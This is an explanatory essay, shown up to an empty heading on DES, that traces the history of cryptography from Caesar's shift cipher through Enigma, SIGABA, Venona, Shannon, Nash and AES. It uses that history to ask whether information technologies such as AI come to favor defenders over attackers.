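# Cryptography as a Precedent for Technology That Comes to Favor Defenders

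## What a cipher does, and what it means for a technology to favor defense

Cryptography is the craft of writing messages that only the intended reader can understand. For centuries, codebreakers, who try to read messages meant for others, had the advantage. As late as the Second World War, governments assembled teams of mathematicians to read each other's encrypted radio traffic, often successfully. Today anyone can download free encryption software, and as far as is publicly known, no government can break its cipher by computation.

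Some people draw a general lesson from this reversal. One commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suspects that encryption is part of a wider pattern in which improvements in information technology give defenders the advantage when both sides have equally good versions of it. If so, artificial intelligence (AI), which is also an information technology, should increasingly favor defenders, provided that enough people have access to it. The commenter adds that attackers can work around encryption, for instance by tricking its users, and that quantum computers will eventually break some of the encryption now in common use, though probably after replacements are ready.

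Tabarrok himself starts from nearly the opposite premise, that technology hardly ever moves the balance between attack and defense very far. He points to the rate of death in war from 1400 to 2013, which swings widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, and to computer crime, which has neither died out nor taken over since the 1970s. Another commenter objects that such figures would not show a large shift even if one had happened, because people do not put valuable things where they cannot defend them. Without strong ciphers, there would be far less online commerce and so less to steal, and an observer in that poorer world might still report that attacks were under control.

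That objection seems right, and it means that damage statistics are not enough to determine whether cryptography is a precedent. Answering that question requires looking at what attackers and defenders can do and what resources they need to do it.

### Ciphers, keys and the cost of breaking them

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key to turn readable text (the plaintext) into unreadable text (the ciphertext). The key is the secret value that lets its holder decrypt the ciphertext, or turn it back into plaintext. The procedure itself can be public.

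The shift cipher, which Julius Caesar used in letters to Cicero around 50 BC, is one of the oldest ciphers. The writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. That number is the key. With a key of 3, S becomes V, and the plaintext SEND GRAIN becomes the ciphertext VHQG JUDLQ. A reader who knows the key moves each letter back three places.

Cryptanalysis means finding the plaintext or the key without having the key to begin with. The crudest way to do it is brute force, trying every possible key. The English alphabet has 26 letters, and a shift of 26 places leaves the message as it was, so the shift cipher has only 25 usable keys. An attacker who has intercepted VHQG JUDLQ can work through them with a pencil:

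| Places moved back | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | UGPF ITCKP |
| 2 | TFOE HSBJO |
| 3 | SEND GRAIN |
| 4 | RDMC FQZHM |

One line reads as English, and the attacker can stop there. The search takes 25 trials at worst and 13 on average.

Cryptographers count such work in bits. A bit is a binary digit, a 0 or a 1, and a string of n bits can take 2^n values. Four bits give 16 values and five give 32, so a choice among 25 keys amounts to a little over four and a half bits. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. Each added bit doubles the number of steps, so 20 bits of security means about a million steps and 40 bits means about a trillion.

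Brute force gives only an upper bound on this figure, because there may be a faster attack. Suppose the attacker guesses that the message begins with SEND. The ciphertext begins with V, which comes three places after S, so the key must be 3 and no search is needed. Against an attacker who can make that guess, the cipher has roughly zero bits of security, however many keys there are. Much of the history of cryptanalysis consists of finding such shortcuts.

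The definition of bits of security counts only known attacks, meaning those that people have found and published. Somebody may have a better attack in secret or find one next year, so a claim of so many bits reflects only what was publicly known when it was made.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is a concept from the study of war. It is roughly how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used it to help explain when states feel threatened enough to strike first. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for the conquest of territory as the cost of the forces the attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs a $3 million army to overcome a $1 million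 one, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, says that a shift in the balance toward defense makes harms less likely and less severe, and that a shift toward offense does the opposite.

A technology has no fixed offense-defense balance, because the balance also depends on who is fighting whom and for what. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with an invented attacker, Countryland, whose weapons are the same in every case. To take half the territory of its mountainous neighbor Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times as much as the defender, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of the territory, Nationplace's small population has to spread itself thin, and the balance drops to 1:1. Against exposed, coastal Stateground,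 Countryland spends only half as much as the defender.

The same goes for ciphers. Reading a message by breaking its cipher and reading it by any means available are different objectives, and each has its own balance between attacker and defender. Much of the confusion about the lesson of cryptography comes from measuring the balance for one objective and drawing conclusions about the other.

Writers also disagree about what to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that they use the term for the stability of relations between rivals, money spent, damage done, the power to coerce, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. Money is also hard to use as a measure, since cost estimates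 for offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million.

Cryptography is easier to measure by comparison, because anyone can count the steps of a published attack and work out how much computation they would take. This is a large part of its appeal as a precedent, but it is also a reason for some caution, because few of the fields where people want to apply the lesson allow similar calculations.

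### Three readings of "favors defense"

People who say that a technology favors defense may mean the relative costs of attack and defense today, the effect of both sides spending more, or the situation once the technology is mature. The same technology can favor defense in one of these senses but not in another.

The cost ratio today is the simplest of them, and the shift cipher shows its weakness. The defender enciphers the message once, while an attacker using brute force may have to decipher it 25 times, so the ratio is up to 25:1. The usual rule of thumb for land war, which Lohn cites, is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. By this standard, the shift cipher favors the defender up to about eight times as much as land war does. Yet it protects nothing, because an attacker can run all 25 trials in a few minutes. A favorable ratio only helps once the attack takes more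 resources than the attacker has, or more than the secret is worth.

The effect of growing budgets is the subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They point out that a fixed ratio contains a hidden assumption. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, and the ratio is all that counts, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. There is no reason why this should hold, so they let the balance vary with what the defender spends. Let A be the attacker's spending, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the success that the attacker can expect. For some chosen level of success S*, their measure is

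R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

or in words, the defender's spending divided by the smallest spending that gets the attacker to S*. This turns Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio upside down, so that a larger value means an easier attack. Suppose that the attacker needs 3 units to beat 1, but needs 10 to beat 2. Then R falls from 1/3 to 1/5 as the defender's budget doubles, and growth favors defense. If R rises instead, growth favors offense.

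Both patterns seem to occur. A wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because an attacker can walk through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's Maginot Line, which Germany went around in 1940, might have served much better in a war where both sides had twice the resources. Missiles show the opposite pattern. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a nine-in-ten chance of stopping its target. On average, one missile in an attack of ten gets through, but ten get through in an attack of a hundred, so the ship is worse off even though its defenses have grown in step with the attack. It could escape this only by filling every path to it with interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way.

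Defenders strengthen a cipher mostly by lengthening its key. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that one more bit adds very little work for the defender and doubles the attacker's work.

A good ratio today does not guarantee good scaling. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender's initial advantage can erode as the defender's own investment grows. Any argument about what happens when both sides spend more also assumes that both sides do, a point *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes about companies facing attackers equipped with AI. The large technical firms can be relied on to invest in their defenses. But if a company invests nothing, an attacker can gain the advantage with some spending, however favorable the scaling law.

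On the remaining reading, a technology favors defense if defenders win once it has developed about as far as it will go and both sides have it. While a field is still moving, defenders may stay safe simply by having better tools than their attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a paper on how AI capabilities spread from leading developers to everyone else, considers what happens when performance approaches a ceiling and this lead shrinks. The outcome then depends on whether the capability fundamentally favors offense or defense, and it may favor offense. The paper suggests that even a very good system for predicting protein structures might not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker system.

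A technology has a defense-favoring endpoint if, once it matures, a competent defender can hold off a far richer attacker at modest cost. This is a much stricter standard than a good ratio, and the shift cipher falls far short of it. The optimistic argument about AI needs such an endpoint because it is about where the technology ends up. How bad things get before then is a separate question, since the technology could still go through a long transition in which new capability helps attackers before defenders have adapted.

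### How to judge the precedent

Whether cryptography really reached such an endpoint depends on three separate questions:

1. Can a rich attacker break the cipher itself?
2. Is the information safe in practice?
3. Is the advantage permanent?

A cipher's security depends only on how much computation it takes to break it. The attacker has the ciphertext, a full description of the procedure, the best published methods and the budget of a large state, and lacks only the key. If every known attack would need far more computation than that budget could buy, the cipher is secure. Bits of security are the right measure of this computation, and are about as precise as any measure in security.

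Safety in practice depends on more than the cipher, because an attacker may be able to get the message another way. A general might encipher SEND GRAIN with a perfect cipher and leave the draft on his desk. Schneier, who has written about cryptography since the 1990s, writes that "math has no agency; it can't actually secure anything." Somebody has to implement the cipher in software, which becomes part of a larger program that runs under an operating system, on hardware connected to a network, and is operated by users. Each of these adds weaknesses that bits of security don't measure. Assessing safety in practice therefore requires evidence of how attackers actually obtain information and how often they succeed.

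Every claim that a cipher is secure is provisional. A cipher can resist all known attacks this year and fail later because a mathematician finds a shortcut or an engineer builds a new kind of machine. How much a failure matters depends partly on how long the secret must be kept. An order for grain is stale within weeks, while a list of informants may need protection for as long as the informants live. It also matters whether defenders can replace a failing cipher before attackers can exploit it.

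Even a cipher that no rich attacker can break today therefore leaves the other two questions open. The strongest cipher cannot protect a message that the attacker can read before its author encrypts it, and the failure to break a cipher today does not prove that nobody ever will. Anyone who cites cryptography as a reason to expect safety from advanced AI needs more than a strong cipher, because hospitals and power grids depend on whole systems staying secure in practice, and a promise that defense wins in the end means that its advantage must be permanent.

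## Before 1945: why codebreakers kept winning

Before 1945 a rich attacker could usually break the cipher itself, and often a poor one could too. A shortage of keys was rarely the reason. The shift cipher has only 25 keys because it slides the alphabet along in order, but a writer can scramble the alphabet instead, so that A becomes M, B becomes X and so on with no pattern. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 such alphabets, written 26!, which is about 4 × 10^26, or 2^88. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019), a booklet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the exact value.

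A computer that tried a billion of the possible keys to a scrambled alphabet every second would need some 13 billion years to try them all. The Data Encryption Standard, a computer cipher the US government adopted in 1977, has 2^56 keys, less than one five-billionth as many. Yet anyone can solve a scrambled alphabet with a pencil in an hour.

### Counting letters

The method is called frequency analysis, and its first known description is by al-Kindi, a scholar in ninth-century Baghdad. Every language uses some letters more than others. In English, about one letter in eight is an E, and T is the next most common. If one symbol always stands for E, that symbol will be about as common in the ciphertext as E is in ordinary writing. The codebreaker counts the letters in a sample of the language and the symbols in the ciphertext, then pairs them in order, starting with the most common.

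Take this message, whose writer kept the spaces between words:

PQKJ LZQ AQPL WC LZQ UAMBK LW LZQ CGQQL XQCWAQ LZQ RQMLZQA LDAKP

Of its 52 letters, 12 are Q and 9 are L, and no other letter appears more than 5 times. So Q is probably E and L is probably T. The group LZQ, which occurs four times, is then T?E, so Z is H. LW is a two-letter word beginning with T, so W is O. WC is then OF, ON or OR, and only F lets CGQQL, now ??EET, form a word, FLEET. XQCWAQ is now ?EFO?E, or BEFORE, so A is R.

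The next words read THE ?E?THER. F, H and L already have their own symbols, which rules out FEATHER, HEATHER and LEATHER, so this must be WEATHER. The last word, T?R??, could be TURNS, and its S also turns RE?T into REST. Filling in the few remaining letters gives SEND THE REST OF THE GRAIN TO THE FLEET BEFORE THE WEATHER TURNS.

All this took 52 tally marks and a dozen or so guesses. That is fewer than a hundred steps, so a cipher with an 88-bit key gave less than 7 bits of security. The key's length didn't help because the codebreaker could work out the key one letter at a time, and could tell that a guess was correct when it produced pieces of words.

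Defenders knew this and tried to disguise the letter counts. A cipher of the Duke of Mantua from the early 1400s gave common letters several symbols each. The Rossignol family, cryptographers to Louis XIV of France, built a cipher that nobody solved until about 1890. But most users didn't have cryptographers that skilled, and they had no good way to tell whether their own cipher was better than the ones that had failed.

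### A cipher with many alphabets

A more systematic answer was to keep changing the alphabet. Giovan Battista Bellaso described a convenient way to do this in 1553, in a cipher that later generations named after Blaise de Vigenère. The writer repeats a keyword above the message, and each letter of the keyword gives the shift for the letter below it: A means no shift, B means one place, C means two. With the keyword BED the shifts are 1, 4 and 3, over and over:

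| Keyword | BED | BED | BED | BED | BEDBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | THE | MEN | AND | THE | GRAIN |
| Ciphertext | ULH | NIQ | BRG | ULH | HVDJR |

The letter H now stands for E in THE and for G in GRAIN, so a simple letter count of the ciphertext reveals very little. Each extra letter in the keyword also multiplies the number of possible keys by 26, so the writer can make that number as large as they like. A 20-letter keyword allows about 2^94 keys, more than the scrambled alphabet does.

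The weakness is that the keyword repeats. Both copies of THE happened to fall under the same part of it, so both came out as ULH, nine places apart. A codebreaker who notices this can infer that the keyword's length probably divides nine. Another repeated fragment, say twelve places apart, would narrow the length to three. Some fragments repeat by accident, so the codebreaker collects many repeats and looks for the factor that most of the distances share.

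Once codebreakers know the length of the keyword, they can work out each of its letters separately. If the keyword has three letters, they put the first, fourth, seventh and following letters of the message in one pile, the second, fifth, eighth and following letters in another, and the rest in a third. Every letter in a pile has the same shift, so each pile is a shift cipher with 25 possible keys, and codebreakers can find the right one by counting letters. A 20-letter keyword gives 20 piles and takes at most 500 trials, instead of 2^94.

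The English mathematician Charles Babbage worked out an attack of this kind in the 1850s but did not publish it. Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, found the method independently and published it in 1863, 310 years after Bellaso described the cipher. Until then, anyone who judged the cipher's security by published attacks would have greatly overestimated it.

Twenty years after Kasiski, the language teacher Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design, so that its safety rests only on a key that its users can easily change (Mucklow, 2015, *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*). An army cannot keep a design secret for long when thousands of clerks have to use it, but it can issue new keys every morning.

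### Enigma and its 10^23 settings

Enigma, the main German cipher machine of the Second World War, followed this principle in theory. Arthur Scherbius, a German engineer, patented it in 1918. According to the university course text *Enigma*, he first sold it to banks and other commercial customers. The German military later adopted its own version.

When an operator pressed a key on an Enigma machine, current ran through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then back through the rotors and plugboard to light a lamp showing the ciphertext letter. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on each face and wires connecting them in a jumbled order, so it acted as a scrambled alphabet. The right-hand rotor moved one place with every key press, and notches made the other two move more slowly. Each letter of a message therefore went through a different alphabet, and the sequence of alphabets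 repeated only after roughly 17,000 letters. This was effectively a Vigenère cipher with scrambled alphabets and a keyword far longer than any message. Letter counts were nearly flat, and there were no repetitions for codebreakers to exploit with Kasiski's method.

The plugboard added cables that swapped pairs of letters before and after the rotors. Assuming that the attacker already knows how each rotor is wired, Miller counts the settings for a typical day of the war like this (the bits follow from his figures):

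| Part of the setting | Choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which three of five rotors, in which order | 60 | 5.9 |
| Starting positions of the rotors | 17,576 | 14.1 |
| Positions of the notches | 676 | 9.4 |
| Plugboard with ten cables | 150,738,274,937,250 | 47.1 |
| All together | about 10^23 | 76.5 |

Enigma had nearly four thousand times fewer keys than a cipher that uses a scrambled alphabet. But nobody could have solved Enigma with a pencil in an hour, so ranking the two ciphers by number of keys puts them in the wrong order. German cryptographers nevertheless took great comfort from the number of Enigma keys. Miller quotes one who judged the machine practically impossible to solve as long as its users handled the keys correctly.

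### What the Poles did

*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), another NSA history, describes how the attack developed. In 1928, Polish codebreakers found that letter counts no longer worked on German messages and realized that the Germans had switched to a machine. They bought a commercial Enigma, but it differed too much from the military version to help. In 1932 their bureau hired three mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. Rejewski wrote equations for the rotor wiring, but they contained too many unknowns. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German cipher agency, had sold documents and some old keys to French intelligence, which shared them with Poland. These filled in enough of the unknowns for Rejewski to calculate the wiring. He also had to guess how the plugboard connected to the first rotor, and found that the Germans had used alphabetical order.

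The Poles could now build copies of the machine, but they still needed the rotor settings, which German procedure helped them find. Each operator chose three letters as the starting position for his message. He set the machine to another position, which he sent unencrypted, and typed his three letters twice in case of radio interference. In Wilcox's example, the message begins with HIT unencrypted, followed by KOSRLB, which deciphers to LERLER. A codebreaker who saw HIT could guess LER. BER tended to go with LIN, and one operator kept using his girlfriend's name, Cillie, so codebreakers called all such lapses "cillies".

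Even careful operators leaked information by typing the letters twice. In about one message in eight, a letter was encrypted the same way both times, as K is in KOSKLB. Only some rotor settings can produce this repeat. The plugboard cannot create or prevent it, because it only swaps letters on their way in and out. Zygalski punched holes in sheets of paper to mark the settings that could produce a repeat, then stacked the sheets that matched the day's messages. Light shining through the whole stack showed a possible setting.

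Rejewski also designed a machine, the bomba, which ran through the more than 17,000 rotor positions. Using the sheets and the machine, the Poles could find solutions within two hours, until the Germans added two rotors to the original three in 1938. Rejewski worked out the wiring of the new rotors too. But there were now 60 possible rotor orders instead of 6, and the Polish bureau could not build the ten times as much machinery it needed. In July 1939, five weeks before the German invasion, the bureau gave its results to the British and the French.

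### How the bombe got around the plugboard

Alan Turing, who joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park that September, did not want to depend on the doubled letters, because the Germans could change that procedure at any time. He based his machine, the bombe, on cribs, which are pieces of plaintext that a codebreaker expects to find in a message. Cribs were surprisingly easy to find. O'Reilly's *Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up*, an appendix to Wilcox's history, mentions a weather station that began its 7 a.m. report every day with the same words about the Bay of Biscay. Some clerks also sent the same text in two ciphers, so if the British could read one, they had a crib for the other.

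The reflector helped to show where a crib belonged. It joined its 26 contacts in pairs, so the current always returned by a different path from the one it had come in on, and no letter could ever encipher to itself. Suppose the ciphertext contains RTWKEBZM and the codebreaker expects the German word for weather, WETTER. If the word starts under the R, its second E falls under the ciphertext E, which is impossible. If it starts under the ciphertext W, the two Ws coincide. Only the position in between survives:

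| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crib | W | E | T | T | E | R |
| Ciphertext | T | W | K | E | B | Z |

A crib of 25 letters rules out about five wrong positions in eight in this way.

The bombe then used loops. W becomes T at step 1, T becomes E at step 4, and E becomes W at step 2, which completes the loop. To test a rotor setting, one can guess that the plugboard swaps W with A. Running A through the rotors at step 1 then gives the letter that the plugboard must swap with T. Running that letter through at step 4 gives E's partner, and running E's partner through at step 2 gives W's partner again. If the result isn't A, the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses for W fail, the rotor setting is impossible, regardless of how the other plugboard cables are connected.

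The codebreakers therefore tested 26 guesses for each rotor setting instead of 150 trillion plugboard arrangements. They could also ignore the notches, as long as the middle rotor stayed still during the crib. This left 60 rotor orders with 17,576 positions each, or about a million (2^20) settings, which a machine could search.

A wrong guess can pass the test of a single loop by luck, so the British looked for cribs with several loops. Gordon Welchman, another mathematician at Bletchley, greatly improved the test with his diagonal board. A cable that turns A into E also turns E into A, and the board built this into the circuit, so that one wrong guess led to many more contradictions. In Wilcox's account, the board cut the surviving rotor settings from thousands to a few, which staff could check by hand. The bombe tested the guesses electrically, letting current spread from one to the next,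 and stopped only at a setting where the current missed at least one of the 26 guesses.

The first working bombes reached Bletchley in August 1940, and the British routinely read German air force and army messages with them. German naval messages were harder to read because the navy chose from eight rotors, enforced its procedures, and encoded much of its text with a codebook before enciphering it. This left the British short of cribs, so they needed to capture German machines and documents. In May 1941, the crew of the submarine U-110 abandoned it and left behind its Enigma, codebooks and lists of keys. That summer, Bletchley read submarine traffic as fast as the Germans did.

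Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, suspected as much, but the German High Command assured him that nobody could break Enigma. In February 1942 he gave his submarines a fourth rotor anyway, along with a new code, and Bletchley could no longer read their messages. Because the four-rotor machines still had to work with the three-rotor ones elsewhere in the navy, the new rotor had a neutral position in which it did nothing. In October two British sailors drowned while recovering the weather codebook that would make it possible to break the new system. In December the British discovered that submarines used the neutral position for weather reports, so they could find the other three settings in the usual way and then try the 26 positions of the fourth rotor.

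German codebreakers had successes too. They read the Allies' convoy cipher, so for months each side moved its ships based on what it read in the other's messages.

### Ciphers that held

Some wartime machines withstood codebreakers, and the best example is SIGABA, which carried high-level American messages. Its design grew out of a successful attack by William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker, on a rotor machine that Edward Hebern had invented and the Navy was testing. Hebern's rotors moved in a regular pattern, so Friedman could treat the rest of the machine as fixed while one rotor turned, and solve it piece by piece. He concluded that the rotors had to move irregularly, and planned to control them with punched paper tape. His assistant Frank Rowlett, who had to make the tapes, thought this was hopeless. *Frank Rowlett's Bright Idea* (Bigelow, 2025) recounts that in May 1934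 Rowlett thought of using a second set of rotors to generate the movements of the first.

In the finished machine, ten rotors only controlled which of the other five moved, and between one and four of those five moved at each key press. Mucklow puts the number of settings at about 2^107 for an attacker who knows all the wiring. The irregular movement probably mattered more than the number of settings, because it removed the fixed background that Friedman had used against Hebern's machine.

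The evidence that SIGABA was never broken is fairly good. A German signals unit began studying its traffic in March 1944 and gave up in September, noting that the work was unprofitable. Captured codebreakers talked freely about their successes and mentioned none against SIGABA. But no German or Japanese analyst ever had the machine to examine, because the Americans kept it under guard and did not show it even to the British. Nobody tested it under the conditions that Kerckhoffs recommended. Mucklow writes that after the war the Americans worried mainly about enemies copying the design, but another NSA history reports that they feared leaks or the amount of accumulated traffic might let foreign codebreakers break it.

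Britain's Typex is a weaker case. It resembled Enigma, and the Germans never solved it, but Erich Huettenhain, a German cryptographer, told interrogators in July 1945 that the Germans had made no great effort to do so. They believed Enigma was unbreakable, so such a similar machine did not seem worth attacking.

The key for a one-time pad is a string of random numbers as long as the message, which sender and receiver use once and destroy. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later proved that no amount of computation can break this cipher. But couriers must deliver as much key as there will ever be text, which tempts users to reuse pages.

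Soviet diplomats and spies used such pads in the 1940s. They turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added numbers from the pad digit by digit, without carrying. Suppose two messages contain the code numbers 3851 and 7204, and the clerk adds the same pad number, 6197, to both. The results, 9948 and 3391, each look random alone. But subtracting the second from the first, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 6657, the same result as subtracting 7204 from 3851 in this way, because the pad number cancels out.

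American analysts found statistical traces of such reuse in telegrams that the US Army had been collecting since 1939, and their project became known as Venona. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) counts more than 2,900 telegrams that the analysts could read at least in part. They could never read passages encrypted with unduplicated pages, so their success depended on how much reuse there was. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), they could read 1.8 percent of the messages that the New York office of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent to Moscow in 1942, when there were few duplicate pages, and 49 percent of those sent in 1944.

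It is still unclear why the Soviets reused pages. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, thinks it was probably the pressure of war as German armies approached Moscow. A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2018) suggests instead that the Soviets thought using a page twice was safe enough. Moscow had an agent, Bill Weisband, in the Russian section of the American codebreaking office from 1945, but it could not undo the reuse because the Americans already had the telegrams. The Americans kept working on them until 1980 and exposed, among others, Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on secrets of the atomic bomb.

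### What machines changed

In the 1840s Edgar Allan Poe invited readers of a Philadelphia newspaper to send him ciphers, and he solved most of them. He could not have done this with Enigma, because cipher machines made letter counting useless. That shut out amateurs and small states. By 1938 even the Polish bureau, which understood Enigma better than anyone else outside Germany, could no longer afford to keep up.

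Attackers with factories did much better. British industry built about 210 bombes for use in England, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1943* (2024) describes over 100 more at a US Navy building in Washington, each weighing 2.5 tons. The bombes were expensive, but the cost did not rise with every message. All the machines on a German radio network shared a daily setting, so one solution exposed everything the network sent that day. The Germans could make the search 10 or 26 times longer by adding rotors, at a small cost per machine, but they had to re-equip whole networks and keep old and new machines compatible. Mechanization thus helped both sides, but it helped large, organized attackers most.

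It also made ciphers harder to judge. Friedman and Rowlett had spent years breaking other people's systems before they designed SIGABA, so they knew which weaknesses to remove. Huettenhain was still telling his captors that Enigma was unbreakable if its users followed the instructions, even though his own side had lost its secrets for most of the war. In 1945, the best test of a cipher that an army could use was to have first-rate codebreakers try to break it. Only a few governments employed such codebreakers, and they kept the results secret.

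## 1945 to 2001: from Shannon's theory to a public standard

Codebreakers in 1945 knew a great deal about breaking particular ciphers, but nobody had published a general theory of how strong a cipher could be. Shannon published one in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which drew on a confidential report he had written around the end of the war. He asked whether any cipher could withstand an attacker with unlimited time and staff.

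### Perfect secrecy and its price

Shannon described what an attacker knows as a list of possible messages, each with a probability. Before intercepting anything, the attacker may think there is a 70 percent chance of an order to send grain and a 30 percent chance of an order to keep it. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext leaves these probabilities unchanged. No amount of computing power can break such a cipher, because the ciphertext gives no information about which message was sent.

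The simplest example has two messages, yes and no, and two equally likely keys. Under key A, yes becomes 0 and no becomes 1. Under key B, yes becomes 1 and no becomes 0. An attacker who sees a 0 knows only that the message is yes if the key is A and no if the key is B, and so has learned nothing about the message.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. Every message must be able to turn into every ciphertext, or an attacker who saw a ciphertext could rule out some messages. A single key always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so each message needs a different key for each ciphertext. There must therefore be at least as many keys as ciphertexts. There must also be at least as many ciphertexts as messages, or the receiver could not tell some messages apart. In practice, this means that the key must be about as long as the message.

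The one-time pad meets this standard. An attacker who tries every possible pad on an encrypted SEND GRAIN will get SEND GRAIN, along with SEND WHEAT, KEEP GRAIN and every other string of nine letters. Shannon thought such systems suited messages between the highest levels of command, where secrecy matters most, or cases where only a few messages are possible. For larger amounts of traffic, delivering the keys is too much trouble.

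With a shorter key, the attacker usually gets enough ciphertext to narrow the possible solutions to one. For a scrambled alphabet, about 30 letters of English are enough. Beyond that point, the message is protected only by the work it takes to find the solution.

Finding the key can take very little work even when there are many possible keys, as the scrambled alphabet shows. If each guess about a symbol ruled out half of the remaining keys, 88 guesses would be enough to find the right one among 2^88. Shannon thought the crucial weakness of most ciphers was that the key could be worked out piece by piece in this way.

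His remedy was to make every small piece of the ciphertext depend on a large part of the key. He also recommended two methods he called diffusion and confusion, which modern designers still use under those names. Diffusion spreads the patterns of the plaintext over long stretches of ciphertext, so an attacker needs far more ciphertext to detect them. Confusion makes the relationship between key and ciphertext so complex that an attacker cannot solve for one part of the key without solving for the rest.

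Shannon had no way of proving that a cipher with a short key would take a lot of work to break. He warned that resisting every known method was not enough, since many ciphers that did so had later been broken by new ones. He suggested two ways to gain confidence in a cipher. A designer could try to describe all possible attacks in general terms and build a cipher that resists them, or could design the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious.

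### Nash's letters to the NSA

In letters to the NSA, published as *John Nash on cryptography*, Nash (1955) proposed classifying ciphers by how fast the work of finding the key grows as the key gets longer. Nash, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on game theory, was then an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NSA declassified the letters in 2012.

Nash thought that the work of breaking a weak cipher, such as a scrambled alphabet, grows like r^2 or r^3, where r is the length of the key in bits. At r^3, doubling the length of the key makes the attacker work eight times as hard. For the strongest ciphers, the work grows exponentially, like 2^r, so going from 64 bits to 128 multiplies it by about 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19).

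Nash conjectured that the growth is exponential for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, especially those in which different parts of the key interact in complicated ways. If so, people could design ciphers that were effectively unbreakable, and "cipher breaking by skilled teams, etc., should become a thing of the past". He could not prove the conjecture even for one special type of cipher, and did not expect anybody else to. He thought the United States should use the principle but keep it secret, so that other countries would not adopt ciphers that the Americans could not break.

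*Nash and the NSA* (2012), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that proving Nash's conjecture for even one cipher would also prove that P ≠ NP. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists didn't formulate the question of whether P equals NP until 16 years after Nash's letter, and it became the most famous open problem in their field. The post disputes Nash's conjecture because plenty of complicated ciphers, including Enigma, turned out to be breakable.

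Nash's conjecture gives a designer very little to go on unless somebody can say in advance which ciphers are complex enough. Enigma is a fair objection to the word "almost" in the conjecture. A defender of Nash could reply that Enigma's parts did not interact enough, since the bombe could test the rotors separately from the plugboard, but someone could make the same kind of reply about any broken cipher.

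Nash's own machine is an example. It stored binary digits in a row of places and at each step rearranged them in one of two secret ways, depending on the last digit of ciphertext. With n places it had (n! × 2^(n+1))^2 keys, so ten places would give about 2^66. Nash believed it was unbreakable in his sense. The NSA told him in March 1955 that his ideas were ingenious but did not meet its security requirements, and wrote in an internal note that the machine "affords only limited security". The agency seems to have been right, since researchers found the machine easy to break after the letters became public, and one online commenter with no claim to expertise reported breaking it in about an hour.

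Nash correctly described how a strong cipher would affect codebreaking, but the cipher he designed was weak, and he had no method for telling a strong cipher from a weak one.

### What a longer key costs each side

The US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and it is now the standard cipher for most purposes. AES shows how much the exponential growth helps defenders when it holds. The table gives the time an attacker trying 10^18 keys a second would need to try every possible key. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through.

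| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18 seconds |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 39 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^13 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years |

This attacker would need nearly 800 times the age of the universe (about 1.4 × 10^10 years) to break a 128-bit key. An attacker with a thousand times the money would still need ten billion years.

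A longer key requires little extra computation from the defender. AES encrypts by repeating a set of operations, called a round, 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, so moving from AES-128 to AES-256 takes the defender about 40 percent more computation, while it multiplies the work of a brute-force attack by 2^128. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure, few technologies can have scaled so strongly in favor of defense.

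All of this assumes that no attack is much better than brute force. If someone found an attack on AES-256 that took r^3 steps, it would need about 17 million steps, which a phone can do in less than a second. The key-length argument shows how secure a cipher is if there are no shortcuts, but it gives no reason to believe that there are none. That reason has to come from somewhere else. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the first cipher for which this question came up in public.

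### The dispute over DES

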